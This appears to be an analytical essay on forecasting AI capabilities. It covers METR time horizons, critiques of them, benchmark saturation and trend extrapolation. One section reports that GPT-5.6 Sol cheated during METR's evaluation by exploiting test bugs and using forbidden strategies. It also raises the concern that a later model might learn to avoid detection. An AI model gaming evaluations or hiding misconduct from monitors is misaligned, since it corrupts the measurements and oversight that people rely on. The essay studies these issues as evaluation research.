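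Cheating can distort a horizon more than any of these errors. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to score better without solving the problem as intended. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

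METR's usual rule is to count a run with cheating as a failure. It also calculated the horizon under two other rules:

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The rules differ in what they assume the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for some of them, while counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Dropping the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the upper end of the interval then reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

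The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the pace of progress METR measured from 2023 onward, that gap equals about 20 months of progress, even though both figures come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far above the range its suite can measure reliably.

To judge the danger, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, so it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

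That conclusion is sensible, but it relies on little new evidence from METR's own test. A forecaster who already knew the trend and OpenAI's scores should not count them again because METR cited them. The test mainly adds a lower bound. Even under the strictest rule, the interval starts at 5 hours, so a much weaker model is unlikely unless METR missed a lot of cheating. The test provides almost no evidence of how far above the trend the model might be, which someone worried about a sudden jump would most want to know.

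METR looks for cheating with keyword searches, AI systems and human readers, and several people review the runs flagged as suspicious. Any cheating they miss counts as success and lengthens the model's measured time horizon. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the resulting error can vary between test setups even for the same model.

How much weight to give a run in which the model cheated also depends on the forecast. A model that exploits a flaw in the test has not shown that it can do the assigned research, so the run should count for little in a forecast of automated research. But the run is some evidence that the model can find weaknesses in software, which matters for a forecast of cyberattacks.

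METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore make the horizon more accurate, or only make the remaining errors harder to find.

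The evaluation was not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information.

### "Against the METR graph"

The most sweeping attack on the time horizon is *Against the METR graph*, in which the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the errors compound so badly that no one can draw meaningful conclusions from the measurements. METR gave no comment before the article appeared, but its researchers have addressed most of the points elsewhere. Some of the objections concern the level of the horizons (how long a task a given model can do), some concern the slope (how fast the horizons grow), and some concern only the uncertainty around both.

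Much of the article is about the human testers, whom METR's staff recruited mainly through their own professional networks. For tasks longer than a minute, the original graph uses about three successful human attempts per task. METR paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed, so Witkin argues that most would earn more by working slowly. The testers also lacked the context that people in the job have. Witkin cites the finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers as near-proof that the human times are inflated.

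The objections about pay and context mainly concern the level of the time horizons rather than their trend. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster and that different conventions could shift horizons by more than 25%, but considers consistency more important than the exact convention. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the slope stays the same. Agents would then reach a given real ability later by a fixed amount of time. At the pace METR measured from 2023 onward, a factor of 5 means a delay of about 10 months and a factor of 18 about 18 months. Such a delay would seriously change a forecast for next year but only modestly change one for 2035.

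Witkin anticipates this reply and denies that the inflation is uniform. Experts might save little time on a two-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one, and then the true growth in horizons would be slower than METR's graph shows. This is the best argument in the article, because it concerns the graph's slope. But over a long period the distortion has to be very large to matter much. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, or 180-fold. If experts needed only a tenth of the listed time for the long tasks, and the times for the short ones were right, the horizon would still have risen 18-fold, and the doubling time would be 1.8 times as long.

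Measurement errors distort estimates of growth more over short periods. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, about a year, the horizon rose from one hour to 12. If only the 12-hour figure were exaggerated, by a factor of four, the true rise would be threefold and the doubling time more than twice as long. Kwa reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that errors in the untimed long tasks could misrepresent how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler found in a reanalysis that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. A forecaster can therefore rely far more on the long-run growth rate than on a claim that growth has recently sped up.

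Another objection is contamination, the presence of test solutions in a model's training data. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in the main part of the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Barry later counted about 15% of the enlarged suite as public. Removing those tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage from the public tasks came from the RE-Bench research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

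Contamination therefore seems to have had little effect on the slope so far, though it could affect a particular model's level. The Opus 4.6 result is more worrying because it shows how much a few tasks can affect a result, whatever the reason the model did well on them.

Witkin also objects that the tasks are artificial. They are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and involve no other people or agents. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR had reported all of this itself, and found that success on the messier half was rising at a similar rate. For the tasks METR has tried, the objection therefore mainly affects estimates of how capable models are, rather than how fast they are improving. Whether the same is true of work that no program can score is an open question. When METR added such work in November 2026,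 its staff judged that none of the tests designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America.

Witkin is right that the published intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. When ErnestScribbler added it, the intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider. Witkin would reply that no calculation can correct for a sample of acquaintances, many of whom did several tasks each. Formulas for random error can't, but we can still estimate how much a bias of a given size would matter. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. This effect is considerably larger than the 14%, and it belongs in a forecaster's uncertainty about the level of the horizons.

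In the comments on the article in Transformer, a reader replied that the graph clearly contains some signal and that the useful question is how much to update on it. Witkin answered that people should not update at all, unless they still doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. Witkin thought similar trends on other benchmarks do not strengthen the case, because many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times and AI companies train hard for all of them.

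The slope of the time-horizon trend should have some effect on forecasts, since it has changed little in every reanalysis so far. A single new model's horizon should often have almost no effect, mostly because a horizon on the trend is what the forecaster already expected. A horizon twice the trend could easily result from the choice of tasks or errors in the human completion times. A horizon ten times the trend would be hard to explain by either, since both affect neighbouring models in much the same way, and a forecaster should take it seriously once METR has ruled out cheating.

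## How fast benchmarks saturate, and what is lost

A benchmark is most informative while the best agents pass some of its tasks and fail others. It is saturated when the best agents score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's suite was nearly saturated within a year of its launch.

### How long benchmarks last

Rough estimates of how long benchmarks last before they saturate range from months to a few years. Ho and colleagues write that most saturate within "years or even months", and Epoch AI gives a range of one to three years. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of its benchmark builders, the host estimates months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones.

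The most systematic evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 text-only benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

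The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%. The index is then 0.86, but it would be 0.05 if all 400 questions were counted. Counting every question leaves the benchmarks in much the same order but moves more than four in five of them to a different grade on the study's five-grade scale. The index can also be high when the leading models all have similarly low scores. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many have. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, as did those curated by experts. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, although only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

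Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as solved once a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scored 80%. By that rule, 27 of 52 benchmarks were solved. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Unsolved benchmarks would be mostly recent even if the pace of saturation were constant, because models have had less time to solve them, so these dates don't show that saturation is speeding up.

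The dates for individual benchmarks vary a good deal:

| Benchmark | Released | Early best result | Later best results | Near its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% in 2023, 90.2% in 2025 | 2024 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science questions) | Late 2023 | 33% | 70% within 15 months | Winter 2025 |
| SWE-bench (agent benchmark; later results are for the Verified subset) | 2023 | 4.4% | 71.7% in 2024, 80.9% in February 2026 | Early 2026 |
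| METR's suite (agent benchmark) | March 2025 | 56 minutes | 12 hours in February 2026 | February 2026 |

The MMLU scores are from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the GPQA scores are from *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). The earlier SWE-bench scores are from Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, which also reports that models neared 100% on the Verified subset in 2025. OpenAI's figure of 80.9% for early 2026 contradicts this claim.

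Some benchmarks last longer than a year. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, started at 13.4% in early 2025, and Lee puts the best score in April 2026 at 44.7%. A benchmark's lifetime also depends on how saturation is defined. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that AI systems overtook human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months. But a test can still separate models that all score higher than people.

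### Why scores follow an S-curve

Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At first even the easiest tasks are too hard, so a better model still fails nearly everything. Later, many tasks are just beyond the model's reach, so a small improvement turns many failures into passes. Near the top, few failures remain, so further improvement adds little to the score.

The simplest model of this uses the same logistic curve as the time horizon. If all tasks are equally hard, a score s corresponds to odds of s/(1 − s), and ability is the natural logarithm of those odds. Equal gains in score then require unequal gains in ability:

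| Gain in score | Odds multiply by | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 3.4 | 1.21 |
| 45% to 55% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 85% to 95% | 3.4 | 1.21 |

If ability grows steadily and the middle gain takes one month, the other two take three months each, and going from 90% to 99% takes six months. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which stretches the curve but keeps its general shape.

When a model scores around 10% on a benchmark, a ten-point gain may be the first sign of a new ability, though on a multiple-choice test it may also come from guessing. Around 50%, the same gain looks just as impressive in a headline but takes the least improvement in ability. Around 90%, it would take a large improvement, but the tasks the model still fails are also the most likely to be faulty.

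MMLU illustrates the last problem. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. If models get all the faulty questions marked wrong, the rise from 86.4% to 90.2% means that their error rate on the sound questions fell by more than half, from 7.6% to 3.5%. Lee also points out that differences between scores of 88% and 93% could be noise.

Chance also makes ability estimates less precise near the ceiling. On 100 equally hard tasks, the standard error of the estimate is 0.2 at a score of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99%.

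### The ceiling of METR's suite

A time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as a wider confidence interval. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the agent fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the suite. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR measured from 2023 onward, going from the lower end to the upper end would take about 16 months. The upper end is also more than twice as long as any task in the suite, none of which exceeded 30 hours.

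METR's January 2026 expansion more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. According to METR, this cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But about three weeks later, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, small choices have large effects. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate was also out of date, because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

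On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Forecasters could still learn that a model's horizon was near or above 16 hours, but not how far above. This uncertainty also made it hard to tell whether progress was speeding up. Opus 4.6 appeared to have twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee notes that nobody could say whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artifact.

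Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks in METR's extended suite of November 2026 that take a person about a working week. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues say capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

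### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful before any model scored 100%. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keep 500 sound ones. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, explaining its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

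The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One set looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests covered work that the agent was not asked to do. In one project, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

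Since 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, about 16% of the benchmark may be nearly impossible to pass honestly. That would put the practical ceiling at about 84%, only about three points above the best score of 80.9%. OpenAI examined the problems that models found hardest, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required that parameter, although the bug report did not clearly ask for it.

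OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it had a stake in the decision to drop it, but the published examples are specific enough for others to check. They show that models had seen some answers. It is less clear how much this raised the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of those problems from memory, that would account for about six points of its score.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and a forecaster who looked only at the total could have misjudged the speed of progress. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured more than tripled, from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even allowing for the wide interval on the 12-hour figure, the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified was poor evidence that coding agents had stopped improving.

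### Tests built to be just out of reach

How fast a benchmark saturates depends on how hard its designers make it, as well as on how fast AI improves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a benchmark "already dead" if the top model starts at 80%. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, suggests going further, with questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

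Under the simple S-curve, the time a benchmark takes to saturate depends heavily on its starting score. If a benchmark that starts at 10% takes a year to reach 90%, then at the same rate of AI progress, one that starts at 0.1% takes about 25 months and one that starts at 80% takes about two months. If designers all aim for the lower part of the curve, benchmark after benchmark will go from nearly zero to nearly solved, whatever the absolute level of ability.

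The record also depends on which benchmarks people keep using. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, it tends to report that benchmark less often or drop it. Only 51% of the 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks in a 2022 count, reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, had results from three or more dates. Akhtar and colleagues mostly studied benchmarks that had appeared in at least five developers' reports or that other researchers cited widely. Developers have the most reason to improve on such benchmarks, which may therefore saturate sooner than less popular ones.

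Another problem with tests of dangerous capabilities is that the latest models may not have been run on them. TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks* tracks nine such tests, and for three of them, covering chemistry, manipulation and self-replication, the best recorded score was 13 months old. The best chemistry score, 66% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives little idea of how close newer models are to the maximum.

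### How far saturation should move a forecast of danger

A benchmark saturating within a year is weak evidence by itself, because it is a common result. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will reach some dangerous capability within three years. A typical new benchmark might have an 80% chance of saturating within a year if AI will reach that capability in time, and a 60% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises the forecast to 25%.

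A benchmark that saturates much sooner than its designers expected deserves more weight. Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work at Epoch AI, intended it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. If such a surprise had a 40% chance when the dangerous capability was near and a 10% chance otherwise, it would raise the same 20% forecast to 50%. This 4-to-1 ratio is probably too high for MirrorCode, because its tasks are specified far more precisely than most real work and because designers who have underestimated AI several times should expect to do so again.

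For forecasting, what a benchmark tests matters more than how long it takes to saturate. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, argues that even a benchmark saturated on release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a list of things models can do. A forecast of cyberattacks should change a lot if models saturate a benchmark of realistic intrusions into defended networks, even if that takes five years, but hardly at all if they saturate one of general knowledge questions.

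A saturated test is much better evidence of an agent's minimum ability than of its maximum. Suppose an agent passes all ten of the hardest tasks in a suite, and the tasks are independent. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would pass all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so the result almost rules out a success rate that low. An agent with a 95% chance on each would pass all ten 60% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance would do so 99% of the time, so the result favors the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.65. But on a job that requires 100 such steps in a row, the 95% agent would succeed less than 1% of the time and the 99.9% agent about 90% of the time.

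A forecaster should therefore raise the lower end of their estimate to the level the test demonstrated and leave the upper end wide until someone builds a harder test. The older trend, other benchmarks and direct trials can narrow that range in the meantime.

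## Extrapolating from benchmark trends

When a test can no longer measure the best agents, a forecaster can still extend the trend from the years when it could. There are several ways to do this, and their predicted dates for the same capability can differ by a year or more.

### Extending the time horizon

The simplest method assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to this formula:

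future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

Rearranging it gives the wait for any target:

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR's older suite could reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. The first three estimates below are from METR, and the last is from Kinniment and colleagues.

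| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 months |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold | 15 months |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold | 10 months |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months |

The doubling times of 7 months and 4.3 months cover different periods, so the fall between them shouldn't be read as ten months of acceleration. METR's January recalculation of the doubling time since 2019 still gave 196 days, or about 7 months. Starting in 2023 instead shortens it to 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. So about half of the fall comes from the later start and about half from the change of tasks, which lowered the horizons of GPT-4 models and raised GPT-5's. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis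 kept the same tasks and hardly changed the doubling time, while replacing a minority of them shortened it by 20%.

Estimates over short periods are even less stable, because they depend on a handful of models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Five months later, METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new.

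The November figure of 3.6 months is also within the 95% interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months that METR gave in January for the trend since 2023. It supports the faster recent pace over the original 7 months, but it is weak evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

For a forecast a year or two ahead, the doubling time usually matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon today is 8 hours instead of 16, AI reaches month-long tasks one doubling later, a delay of 2.9 to 7 months. Using the slowest of the four rates instead of the fastest delays the date by 14 months.

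### From release date to benchmark score

A time horizon can grow without limit, but most benchmark scores stop at 100%, so a straight line through them eventually passes the maximum. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoid this by working in two steps. They predict a model's general capability z from its release date x, and then its benchmark score y from that capability:

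z = c·x + d

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b))

The first equation is a straight line. Pimpale and colleagues fit it only to models that set a record when they came out, because they want to predict how well the best model at a given date will perform. The second is an S-curve, which they fit to all the models in their data. The letters a, b, c and d are constants chosen to give the closest fit.

They tried two measures of general capability. One is the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' responses they prefer. They also tried training compute in place of the release date.

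Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods on 38 models, which they divided into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group, predicted the next, and repeated this with more groups. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the date to predict a model's Elo rating, and the rating to predict its score, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using the principal component in place of Elo reduced it to 8.2. Using compute instead of the release date gave larger errors overall, and compute combined with Elo had an error of 19.7 points. The researchers chose the release date and Elo for their real forecasts because nearly all leading models have public Elo ratings. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these results are limited evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

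A February 2025 study used the method to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. Its low-elicitation forecasts assume a plain scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, while its high-elicitation forecasts extrapolate from the best published results. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the plain scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of strong performance (95% interval) |
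|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates assume high elicitation for the first two benchmarks and low elicitation for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts.

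The best score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 80.9%, six points below the high forecast and far above the low one. This is a good result for the method, which typically missed by more than that in earlier tests. Faults in the benchmark may explain the shortfall. OpenAI's audit implies that agents could honestly solve only about 84% of the problems, but the S-curve assumed a maximum of 100%. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts were too low because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, but on this benchmark the high forecast was too high.

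The other two forecasts are harder to grade. The low Cybench forecast assumes a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, so a later agent could beat it by using more messages or tokens, even if the underlying trend was right. The RE-Bench problems are now part of METR's timed suite, which scores each run as a pass or a fail, so there is no average score to compare with the forecast of 0.73. However, these problems accounted for nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's advantage on public tasks in February 2026, which suggests the RE-Bench forecast was not wildly optimistic.

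The small gap between the two Cybench forecasts may be the most instructive result for dangerous capabilities. The forecasts differed by 11 points, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, and Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to how little effort people had put into Cybench. A "high-elicitation" forecast extends what people have already achieved, so it is likely to be too low for a hazardous task that few have tried to get models to do well.

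### Many benchmarks on one scale

Elo ratings depend on users' preferences and on which models are in the pool. Ho and colleagues estimate general capability from benchmark scores instead, and link the benchmarks through the models they share. The score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The slope α is larger when a benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

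Suppose every slope is 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. X scores 50% on a newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model Y has been run only on the newer benchmark, where it scores 88%, so its capability is 4. The formula predicts that Y would score about 98% on the old benchmark. Ho and colleagues solve for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

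New benchmarks join the scale as old ones saturate, so the trend can span many years. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The capability of the best models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If this trend continues, the best model will reach about 4.4 in October 2028.

To give these units some meaning, Ho and colleagues fit a conversion to METR's horizons, in minutes:

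time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling time of about 4.1 months. This is close to METR's own 4.3 months, but the agreement is weak confirmation. The figure of 3.69 comes from fitting the conversion to METR's data, so the converted trend was bound to resemble METR's.

The combined scale is nevertheless a better guide to horizons than most single benchmarks. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average for every model, so extending its trend alone is a poor way to forecast performance on long tasks.

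Converting scores to time horizons becomes unreliable far beyond the data. Ho and colleagues give the October 2028 horizon as 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting a score of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 weeks of full-time work. An error of 0.2 units, about the spread among the ten best models in the study, would double or halve the horizon. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimates from its internal work. Much of that gap probably reflects the difference between test tasks and real work, but the gap is a good reason not to read a converted score as a forecast of what agents can do in a company.

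### Exponential growth or an S-curve

All of these extrapolations assume that the trend will continue. Growth that eventually levels off can look exponential for a long time. If horizons follow an S-curve with a ceiling K, then:

h = K / (1 + e^−r(t − t₀))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling and growth in hours per month starts to slow. Dividing this curve by the exponential it resembles early on gives exactly 1 − h/K. At 5% of the ceiling, the S-curve is therefore 5% below the exponential. At half the ceiling, it is half the exponential, and that factor of two is about the margin of error on a single METR horizon. Forecasters therefore can't tell the two curves apart from the data until the slowdown is well under way.

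Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and the early doubling time is 3.6 months. The forecast then depends almost entirely on a ceiling that today's data barely constrain:

| Ceiling | Shortfall from the exponential today | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12 months |
| 1,000 hours | 1.6% | 13 months |
| 200 hours | 8% | 21 months |
| 100 hours | 16% | Never |

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

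That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different kinds of error. They measure error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% counts far more than missing GPT-4's by half, so the last few models largely determine which curve fits better.

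Later results have also ruled out this particular S-curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best horizons around June 2025 were roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

An S-curve with a higher ceiling is still possible, and Ge and colleagues' more general argument does not depend on the date they estimated. They treat capability as the product of separate technologies, such as a base model and the training that teaches it to reason, each with its own S-curve. They prove that the product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026.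 If they are right, a forecaster who extends the exponential is assuming that new techniques will keep arriving in time to replace the old ones. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and accept that the data alone cannot rule out either that or a slowdown. To judge how likely a slowdown is, a forecaster also has to consider what drives progress, such as spending on computing power and the supply of new training methods.

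### Whether the scales have a unit

A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that none of these scales has a meaningful unit. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but a percentage point on a benchmark, a unit of the ECI or a doubling of the time horizon may not be the same increase in capability everywhere on its scale. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but to claim that progress is speeding up, we also need to know by how much.

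The ECI, for example, has risen in roughly a straight line, which suggests steady progress, while time horizons, measured in hours, curve sharply upward, which suggests explosive growth. Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, and Ho and colleagues' formula converts one into the other. If an hour of horizon were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

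The ECI's units come from the assumed S-curve. With a slope of 1, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because even replacing ECI scores with the models' rank order gives similar results.

Lewis worries more that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could still rise as fast as before. Ho and colleagues' method can detect such a slowdown only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data show only how the models rank. Lewis therefore suspects that the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons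 could be a shared measurement artefact.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability from the tasks it passed, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Measuring in human hours therefore does not fully explain the straight line on METR's chart, although the estimates still rely on a logistic curve and on METR's choice of tasks.

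However, the relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI may be different on longer tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, though they are 15 times as long. A month of work (167 hours) is only about 10 times as long as 16 hours. If difficulty rises just as little over that range, agents could reach month-long tasks almost at once, but if it rises unusually fast, they could take years.

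The best reply to Lewis is that forecasters can often do without a unit of capability, because they only need the date of an event, such as the first time an agent passes half of a set of month-long tasks. That date is the same on every scale. The choice of scale still affects the prediction, but we can test the choice by checking whether its predictions come true. METR published its exponential trend in March 2025, and the horizons it measured over the rest of that year were consistent with it.

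Some claims about speed also hold on any scale. If one company takes 12 months to get from one level to another and a second takes six, the second is twice as fast between those levels. A smooth change of scale can bend a trend gradually, but it can't create or remove a sudden change of speed on a particular date. Changing the benchmarks could do either, so the comparison should use the same tests before and after that date.

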